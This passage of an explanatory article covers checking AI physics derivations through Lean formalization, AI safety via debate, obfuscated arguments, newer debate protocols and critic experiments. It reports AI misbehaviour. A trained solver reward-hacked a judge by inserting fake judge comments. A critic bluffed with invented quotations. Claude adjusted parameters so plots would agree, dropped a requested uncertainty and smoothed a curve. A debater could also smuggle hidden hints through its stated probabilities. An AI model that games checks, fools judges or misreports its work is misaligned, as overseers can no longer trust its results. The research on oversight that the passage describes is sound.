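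The initial translation can also fail. Huang and Deng cite an earlier test in which a strong model perfectly formalized only 38 of 150 statements. They also cite a more encouraging result on 303 logic problems, where models tended to report failure rather than force through an unfaithful proof, even when the prompt encouraged them to do so.

### How much physics is in Lean

Only a small part of physics has been formalized in Lean so far, mostly work that was already close to mathematics. *Formalization of QFT* describes a Lean construction of the simplest quantum field theory in four dimensions, whose particles don't interact, and a proof that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. The developers used AI coding assistants and present it as a proof of concept. Another project, *lgt*, contains a complete proof of a mass gap for a form of Yang–Mills theory on a grid. It doesn't solve the Millennium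 Prize problem, because the proof covers only strong coupling and physicists recover continuous spacetime at weak coupling.

Most results in theoretical physics are not theorems. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, observes that physicists trust many arguments for which no rigorous proof is within reach. He therefore states the physical assumptions as axioms and uses Lean to codify what follows from them. His example is the Seiberg–Witten solution, an exact result about a relative of Yang–Mills theory. Physlib takes a similar approach. Its contributors start where a physics paper would, derive the consequences, and leave the foundations for later.

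This makes formalization possible for ordinary physics, but people still have to judge the premises. It works best when a derivation has few assumptions and many steps, since the physicist reviews only the assumptions, the definitions and the final statement. If a calculation makes a new approximation every few lines, each approximation would need a new axiom or a proven bound on the error, and the list of things to review could become nearly as long as the derivation.

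The labor needed to write the code is falling quickly. OpenAI's models finished the million-line Yang–Mills formalization about five weeks after the written proof, which no human team could have done. Reading the code has not sped up in the same way. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Hindustan Times reported his remarks alongside the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof.

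## Debate and flaws that no one can locate

Lean can check a derivation only after somebody has translated it into code, whereas debate uses ordinary language. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides who wins. The judge doesn't have to read the whole derivation, because the debaters narrow their dispute to a single step.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI models in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this holds for a given kind of question.

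"AI safety via debate" compares debate to the game of Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move was good, but if two professionals play on to the end, the amateur can count the score. That one line of play is evidence about all the others, as long as both players chose their moves well.

### A debate about ten steps

In the earlier example, a solver used a cylinder's moment of inertia for a solid sphere rolling down a ramp. Suppose the ramp now levels out at the edge of a table 0.80 m high, and the question is how far from the table the sphere lands. One debater, Alice, defends this solution:

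1. Energy conservation gives Mgh = ½Mv² + ½Iω².
2. The sphere rolls without slipping, so ω = v/R.
3. The moment of inertia is I = ½MR².
4. The energy of the spin is therefore ¼Mv².
5. Substituting this into step 1 gives Mgh = ¾Mv².
6. The speed is v = √(4gh/3).
7. With h = 0.70 m, v = 3.02 m/s.
8. A fall of 0.80 m takes 0.404 s.
9. The sphere keeps its horizontal speed as it falls, so it travels a distance of v times 0.404 s.
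10. The distance is 1.22 m.

Step 3 is false, and the correct distance is 1.26 m. The other debater, Bob, says that the equation in step 5 is already wrong. Alice stands by it, so the dispute moves to steps 1 to 5. Bob accepts steps 1 and 2 and rejects step 3. The judge can then look up one moment of inertia and ignore the other nine steps. Halving the disputed steps each round finds the false one in at most four rounds for ten steps and twenty for a million.

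If the judge has no table to consult, the debate can continue. Bob could cut the sphere into thin discs and point out that a disc's moment is half its mass times the square of its radius. Every disc except the middle one has a radius smaller than R, so the total is less than ½MR². Alice has to reject one of these statements, and each is simpler than the claim they started with.

Bob has to name the first false step. If he attacked step 4, the judge would see that it follows from step 3, and Bob would lose even though Alice's answer is wrong. The rule also protects Alice when her derivation is correct, because Bob can't move on to dispute another step after naming one.

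Irving and colleagues imagine a judge using this method on a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters would narrow the dispute to an inference that the judge could follow without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, since people may be bad at checking statements full of unfamiliar words.

### The result from complexity theory

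Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge limited to calculations of manageable length can answer only easy questions without help. If one model proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. Irving and colleagues showed that with two debaters, the same judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory and unlimited time.

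For example, a debate could settle how a simulation ends after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could run. Alice states the final result and the result at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the half Bob picks, and after 100 halvings they disagree about a single step.

The theorem assumes perfect play, so Bob has to know the correct state at the midpoint of a simulation that nobody can run. It also assumes that the judge never errs on the last small question, and that the state of the simulation is short enough to write down. The halving method fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice could pick random events that each look plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely outcome. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real models to reach its limits.

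### Debates between people about physics

In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Writeup* on debates in which people took the place of the models. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

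Informal debates didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on each and could question the debaters. The dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The researchers therefore split debates into rounds, with each new round about one claim from the round before, and chose the winner based on the last round.

Ambiguous words were the next problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "displacement" refers only to the ice, it does increase, but the water level needn't rise. If it also includes the air, an increase would raise the water level, but displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

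The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent that has seen nothing after the disputed statement, so the copy can't adapt its answer to the later argument. With human debaters, the researchers approximated this by going back to an earlier round when an answer came as a surprise. Cross-examination should suit physics, where a solver can switch conventions halfway through a derivation. Alice would have to keep to one answer if asked at the start whether a coupling multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators.

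Debate doesn't help when the debaters don't understand the argument themselves. Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that the distances would be equal without friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther, and she couldn't find the flaw in it. Under the rules, an argument that the opponent can't fault counts as correct, so the honest side could lose.

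### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a long argument that is known or suspected to be wrong, although nobody can say which step fails. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. Their examples include the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

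To construct an argument whose flaw no one can locate, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both assertions in the same way. The debater doesn't know which assertions are false, so questioning can't reveal the flaw.

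Barnes and Christiano give a version of this problem in pure logic. Suppose F is false and nobody knows whether A is true. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. Either way, exactly one is false. Splitting each assertion again, with new claims that nobody can decide, gives four assertions, and seven rounds of splitting in all give 128, still with only one false.

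Flaws in a derivation can be just as hard to find when no one has hidden them on purpose. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%. Yet a judge who inspects one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. Finding that step true is almost worthless as evidence, because it raises the probability that the whole derivation is right only from 36.6% to 37.0%.

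The judge can't solve this problem with a fixed rule for arguments in which nobody can find a flaw. If the judge trusts them, obfuscated arguments win, but distrusting them lets a dishonest debater defeat a long, honest argument by insisting that it must contain a flaw somewhere.

In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the debaters also often disagreed so little about the final claims that a judge had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favor the honest side. The report describes how to construct obfuscated arguments but gives no figures for how often they fooled judges. A reply in the comments says that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The physics examples are therefore evidence that the problem arises in practice, but they don't measure how common it is.

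In physics, the honest debater may be able to argue from a failed test if the judge can follow it. Such a test can show that a result is wrong without locating the error, as with the simulated-density formula that gave the wrong answer for small fluctuations. Barnes and colleagues considered this approach for the perpetual-motion argument, but they wanted a method that wouldn't require judges to weigh two large arguments against each other. The approach also fails when an expert's confidence comes from experience. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably confident of many more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step.

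### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her complete argument in steps a person could check. Bob reads all of it and names the step he disputes, and the judge checks only that step.

In this protocol, the honest side needs little more computing power than it takes to work through the argument, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Obfuscation fails because Bob can examine every step. However, debate can no longer settle questions whose arguments are too long to write down, and the appeal of the original theorem was that it could.

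The guarantee assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole argument, and that the debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step. When people disagree about a step, Alice states what share of them would accept it. If Bob objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with Alice's figure.

This version also assumes that small shifts in human judgment don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If the probability that people accept each step changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion must change by at most K points. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of K. With the constants in the published protocol, one dispute would take millions of judgments even if K were 1. The theorem shows that this number needn't grow with the length of the argument, but not that it is practical. Brown-Cohen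 and his coauthors leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some kinds of question.

### Putting probabilities on the claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then says whether his estimates are too high or too low and chooses a claim for the next round. A human judges the last claim. Alice's reward increases with the size of Bob's error, but only if she gets the direction right.

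Suppose Alice divides a flawed 100-step derivation into ten parts, and neither debater knows which part contains the flaw. Bob says that exactly one part is wrong and gives each a 10% chance of being wrong. Alice will probably choose a sound part, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part into ten, he will be off by about 1 point on each. She gains very little, because she can't locate an error in his estimates any better than he can locate the flaw in her argument.

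The guarantee has two parts. First, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that takes similar computing power and keeps her reward low when she is wrong. This holds on average over many questions, not on each one, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The bound on Bob's work grows at least eightfold with each claim Alice adds to a round, so she can make only a few at a time. Second, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answers to the smaller claims and her argument is stable.

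Stability means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Without this condition, Bob could defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct.

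An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error.

### Checking a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen, describes a simpler protocol. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, in which case Alice loses immediately, or choose one of them at random, using calculated probabilities, for the next round.

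Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her conclusion. The table shows how many of the papers she counts must be unsound or unsupportive if she is wrong, and how likely Bob is to pick one of them at random. The last row is for a derivation in which every step is necessary. The number ρ is the same as in the stability condition.

| What Alice claims | False claims if her conclusion is wrong | Chance that Bob picks one | ρ |
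|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support it | At least 50 of 99 | 51% | 2 |
| 66 of the 99 support it | At least 17 of 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of the 99 support it | At least 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
| All 100 steps are true | At least 1 of 100 | 1% | 100 |

With d rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can recognize, so repeating the debate somewhat more than ρᵈ times will almost certainly expose Alice. This guarantee holds for each question individually, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantee still assumes a reliable judge and an agreed rule for how the smaller claims support the larger one.

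The protocol saves little work on a derivation in which every step is necessary. Splitting the derivation into halves gives ρ = 2 in each round, and 100 steps take seven rounds. Since 2⁷ is 128, Bob would need more random debates than there are steps. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using verdicts without any information about the pattern behind them.

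*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. As Li and colleagues summarize it, the method works if the result still holds when a small share of the judgments are wrong, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. Some symbolic calculations may have such a pattern, but there is no obvious reason to expect one in physicists' opinions about approximations.

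### What an accurate debate can still convey

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes a debater who tries to win while also passing on information about something the judge didn't ask about. It uses the 2023 protocol, in which the debater, Alice, only has to state probabilities close to the true ones. She could state 50.1% instead of 50% to hint at "yes", or 49.9% to hint at "no", and still win.

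One such shift conveys little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a persistent bias across several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work. Their result is mathematical and isn't evidence that current models do this. In a physics debate, Alice would have even more freedom than the protocol gives her, since she could choose which correct facts to mention and in what order. A judge could reach the right verdict about a derivation and still form a slanted view of the theory behind it.

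### Which assumptions hold in physics

A derivation of a few hundred steps is short enough to write out and for a model playing Bob to read in full, so length is not the main obstacle. Disputes about algebra, signs and units also suit the 2023 protocol, because a judge with a computer algebra program can settle most of them. The assumption most likely to fail is that somebody can reliably judge each step once Bob has pointed to it.

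Approximations are the clearest example. For the pendulum released at 90 degrees, Bob can object to replacing sin θ with θ and show the judge that the approximation is poor, because sin θ is 1 but θ is 1.57 radians. In a research calculation, estimating the neglected terms may be as hard as solving the original problem. Alice and Bob would then reach the disputed step without a simpler calculation to show the judge.

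Bob may also have no false step to name, because approximations that are each acceptable can add up to a large error. Alice could reduce this problem by stating a limit on the error from each approximation and on the total. Bob could then challenge one of these limits or how she combined them. If people's opinions about an approximation vary, the K in the 2023 protocol can be as large as the number of such judgments in the derivation. Debate therefore suits a long calculation with three doubtful approximations much better than one with thirty.

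Stability is more plausible for arguments from evidence than for derivations. A claim supported by dozens of experiments can survive a few bad ones, but one wrong factor can ruin a derivation. The later protocols therefore help least with the kind of argument theoretical physicists usually write.

Debate also depends on Bob thinking of the right objection. The decisive objection to Hsu's paper, that its criterion doesn't distinguish linear theories from nonlinear ones, is short enough for a judge to follow. But the models that Oppenheim asked to review the paper didn't find it, and if both debaters miss the same flaw, the judge won't hear about it.

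The judge of a debate may also hold a mistaken belief about the answer. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. A specialist who had learned that single-minus gluon amplitudes are zero might have ruled against a debater who correctly said otherwise. The theorems about debate don't cover this case, because they assume that the human judges each small claim correctly. Oppenheim and Diósi still disagree about whether Weinberg's local theory respects relativity, so the outcome of a debate on that question could depend on which of them judged it.

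## Experiments with critics, debaters and weaker judges

Real judges make mistakes, so researchers also test debate and similar methods by having a stronger model help a weaker judge. They usually choose problems with known answers, so they can tell whether the help improved the judge's verdicts.

### Four ways of helping a judge

Suppose the judge has to evaluate the trace that uses a cylinder's moment of inertia for a solid sphere, and doesn't know either formula. Researchers have tried four arrangements:

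- A critic reads the trace and lists its flaws. The judge sees the trace and a specific objection, such as "step 3 uses the formula for a cylinder", but the critic may miss the real flaw or invent another.
- A consultant argues for one answer. The judge sees a case for 3.02 m/s or for 3.13 m/s, and nobody contradicts it.
- Two debaters argue against each other. The judge sees both cases and each side's reply to the other.
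- A prover is trained to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. The judge sees only the solution, but it should be easier to follow.

Some evidence from simpler tasks supports using critics. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critique. Consultants are riskier. For example, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, mentions a test in which an AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. In some experiments the researchers assign the consultant an answer, which may be wrong, while in open consultancy the consultant defends its own answer.

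Recchia and colleagues also describe a prover-verifier experiment in which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions and a "sneaky" one for convincing wrong solutions. The verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. On grade-school mathematics, this method produced solutions that were easier to check but slightly less accurate than those produced by training for correctness alone.

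### Finding flaws that experts have marked

A judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. To detect this, researchers need solutions in which experts have already marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets of such solutions.

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the flaws | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions | Made most drafts subtler and marked the first error |
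| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions from a collection that spans mathematics, physics, engineering, computing and finance | GPT-4 inserted errors into experts' solutions | Wrote the original solutions; the researchers checked each inserted error |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians assessed each answer |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both right and wrong answers | At least two specialists reviewed every sentence |
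| Python650 | 648 programs, half of them with a bug | GPT-4 inserted bugs and wrote arguments about each program | Two programmers assessed each program and its arguments |

The first two datasets contain the science and mathematics. Most of the 20 experts who worked on GPQA Diamond Plus had a relevant PhD. They were told to make the flaws subtle enough to fool a non-expert with web access, but to keep the first error unambiguous. They revised 165 of 198 drafts.

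The researchers asked models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where. A Claude model then compared each description of an error with the experts' description.

| Model | GPQA: flawed solutions flagged | GPQA: sound solutions flagged | GPQA: right error named | TheoremQA: flawed solutions flagged | TheoremQA: sound solutions flagged | TheoremQA: right error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
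| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 45.8% | 31.4% | 85.3% | 34.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 34.1% | 41.0% | 82.2% | 28.9% | 52.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 62.3% | 53.4% | 93.7% | 47.4% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 41.9% | 65.4% | 94.7% | 31.6% | 64.2% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 44.5% | 61.8% | 98.9% | 23.2% | 74.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged nearly all the flawed science solutions, but it also flagged most of the sound ones. In at least 44% of the flawed solutions it flagged, it did not name the error the experts had marked. A judge who relied on it as a critic would have rejected many sound solutions, and would often have rejected flawed ones for the wrong reason.

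The same team later tested stronger models. In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report that the best model identified the right error in 69.1% of the flawed GPQA solutions and 87.4% of the TheoremQA ones. With no human readers for comparison, they estimated a rough ceiling by giving OpenAI's o3 both the sound and the flawed solution and asking it for the first error. Its answer matched the marked error in 78.5% and 90.5% of cases, respectively, so the best model was already fairly close to that ceiling.

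All the flawed science and mathematics solutions end in a wrong answer, except four TheoremQA solutions whose inserted errors happened to leave the answer correct. A model that can solve the problem can therefore flag most flawed solutions without reading the argument.

Part of Python650 tests the opposite case, with arguments that correctly say whether a program works but give faulty reasons. The best model named the marked flaw in 40.1% of these arguments, compared with 76.8% of those that reached the wrong verdict. This is consistent with the trouble checkers have with physics derivations that contain an error but reach the correct answer. However, a second programmer named the same flaw as the first in only 26.4% of the arguments with correct verdicts, so part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what the flaw is.

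The scores cover each dataset as a whole, so they don't measure how well models find errors in physics specifically. Recchia and colleagues also warn that planted flaws may differ from those that models produce when trained to deceive or win debates.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Some early successes with debate came from reading tests. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. The judge's accuracy improved as the debaters became more skilled.

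*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that debate's advantage in such tests shrinks when the judge can read the whole text, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding evidence. In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the full problem and the proposed answer, which is closer to reviewing a physics derivation.

The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. The same model, acting as critic, stated whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the answer. The baseline, open consultancy, was the same setup without the critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly.

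| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts with the judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
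| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss critic was no better than the unaided judge at this, and its judge mostly summarized what the critic had written. The gap in problem-solving ability was almost the same in the first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, so it doesn't explain why the results differed.

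In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. A critic could give the judge something concrete to test, such as an input on which a program fails. In physics, a critic of the sphere trace could similarly point out that the trace predicts a tie in a race between a sphere and a cylinder.

A single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit. Without the later rebuttals, the successful judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. In the successful code pairing, adding a second consultant to match debate's computing power did not close the gap with debate.

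The explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. The gain for the first pair also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The critic was free to agree with the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about critics rewarded for objecting.

Mathematics proved hard to use as a test. The companion blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the researchers abandoned the OMNI-Math dataset because of poor answer quality. The paper mentions pilot debates on mathematics problems graded by their final answers, and suggests grading against written criteria next.

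### Debate as a training signal

A judge's verdicts can also serve as rewards in training, but a model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic makes this harder in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

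Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or another participant. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

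Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. With no word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50–150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, often inventing quotations from the solution. Allowing the solver to reply made the judge more reliable. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, even though they had little effect in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

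A better critic is not always more persuasive. When the researchers trained a critic with the known answers, it learned to recognize correct and incorrect solutions. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, progress was slow. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The model in that study could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

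The main limitation for physics is that Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer, and told the judge to do the same. Even if the critic finds a false step, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is right, which removes much of the advantage of narrowing a dispute to a single step.

This scoring can also penalize a critic for being right. In the race between the sphere and the hoop, a solver who uses the cylinder's moment of inertia still correctly predicts that the sphere wins. A critic who reports the wrong formula would lose if the judge followed the instructions. Training critics with this scoring would discourage them from reporting errors in solutions that reach the correct answer.

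The researchers also tried training without a critic but with solutions in short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then fell rapidly, so the numbered steps did not protect this judge from being exploited.

### Whether weaker models can follow the reasoning

A judge also has to understand the solution. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models longer and longer excerpts from the start of a stronger model's reasoning, each time asking them to finish the problem. They used the weak models' average accuracy, which they call transfer utility, to measure how much the reasoning helped.

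The study collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and GPQA's graduate science questions, which include physics. The main weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B.

More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weak readers less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate, ranked first and third. Both wrote at length, which gives the reader more steps but also more text to check.

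A reader who can continue an argument may still be unable to find its errors. The researchers used only reasoning that led to correct answers. Given the first three steps of the sphere trace, a weak reader could finish the algebra and get 3.02 m/s without questioning the moment of inertia. Roytburg and colleagues do report some evidence that transfer utility predicts how well weak models verify mathematics and logic, but the link is weaker for reasoning that depends on facts, and physics derivations involve both kinds of reasoning.

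### From these experiments to long physics derivations

Most of the solutions and arguments in these experiments are much shorter than a research derivation. The legal, surgical and Lojban arguments in CELS average 10 to 13 sentences. A critic can say in a few words that a sphere is not a cylinder, but explaining why an approximation on page 20 fails may take a separate calculation, which the judge then has to check. A 150-word limit could keep the critic from explaining this, but removing the limit could let a verbose critic win.

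The gap in ability between the judge and the model it oversees may also be greater in physics. The judge used by Kenton and colleagues could solve about two-thirds of the mathematics problems itself, while a judge of a research derivation may be unable to solve any of it. The puzzle results are more encouraging, because debate helped Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only 12.5% of the problems alone. But it could test a proposed rule on the example grids, whereas a physics derivation often comes with no worked examples. Elasky and colleagues also cite a study of four oversight games in which every method became less successful as the gap in ability grew.

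The reading tests have no close equivalent in physics, because quoting a textbook rarely settles whether a result applies, whereas quoting a story can settle what happened in it. When GPT-5.6 Sol misused a center-of-mass argument for an exploding projectile, the textbook principle it relied on was correct. A program could detect invented quotations, but the judge would still have to decide whether the quoted result's conditions hold.

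In both 2026 debate experiments, the same model wrote the solution and criticized it, which makes shared errors more likely. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the successful judges were about as accurate as their critics, which erred mostly by approving wrong answers. A critic from another company might miss different errors, but would not necessarily help in training. Kenton and colleagues saw no improvement in preliminary runs with critics that did not learn alongside the solver.

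Neither of these debate papers tests physics. The earlier debates about *Thinking Physics* used human debaters and short questions. The AI debate used to label the 237 physics traces had no weaker judge, because one of the debaters gave the final verdict.

The missing experiment would give weaker judges the same long derivations with either no help, one critique, a consultant or a full debate. Judges would get credit for rejecting a derivation only if they named its first false step. The researchers would also have to vary the length of the derivations and compare critics from the solver's model family with critics from others. The 107 flawed physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues collected could be used for a pilot, although only two reach a correct answer through a failed argument.

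## What expert physicists catch and miss

In the experiments on critics and debaters, most judges were AI models, and the researchers already knew the right answers. In physics research, the judge is usually a physicist, and often nobody knows the answer. Three projects from 2025 and 2026, all using versions of Anthropic's Claude, produced detailed accounts of what physicists found in the model's work and how they found it.

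### A calculation with 110 drafts

In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum chromodynamics. The calculation involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the task was to correct the prediction there.

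He chose the kind of problem he would give a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself. He gave the model only text prompts and never edited its files or pasted in his own calculations. By the end of the third day, the model had completed 65 of 102 planned tasks and written a professional-looking 20-page draft. The project went through more than 110 drafts.

When he read the draft closely, he found that the model had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors. When he asked about a suspicious term containing ln 3, the model replied that it had only masked the problem. After a couple more days of corrections, the model reported no further mistakes when he asked it to check. It also produced a plot with an uncertainty band that looked just as he had hoped. But it had dropped one of the three kinds of uncertainty he had asked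 for, on the grounds that those variations were too large, and had then smoothed the curve.

A worse error remained at the start of the paper. The model had copied part of its factorization formula from a different physical system without adapting it. A factorization formula splits a prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately, such as the original collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy radiation. Every later result depended on the formula, so this was a coherent error. Schwartz didn't spot it right away because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm what was wrong. The model then fixed it after a single prompt to derive a new jet function from first principles.

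He doesn't say in his account what first made him suspect the formula. He found many smaller errors by having the model run tests that are standard in the field, such as checking that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary energy scale and that its first few terms match a direct calculation. Each test revealed bugs in the equations or the code. The model needed only about five minutes per test, but he had to tell it which ones to run.

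He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among all three models was usually a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed terms. None of them could correctly do a standard subtraction that removes infinities, which left a stray log(4π) in the result. This is a small but direct example of models from different companies making the same mistakes.

The final plot, which the physicist believes is correct, looks similar to the one the model had doctored. A specialist who only checked the plots against their own expectations could have accepted either.

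### A proof whose conclusion was already known

If you keep adding spheres to a box, they eventually lock into a rigid but disordered arrangement, which physicists call jamming. In 2014, Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues studied this transition in infinitely many dimensions, where the theory becomes simpler. They calculated two numbers that govern the contact forces and the gaps between spheres, a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787. The two numbers added up to 1 to the full precision of the calculation, but nobody could prove why.

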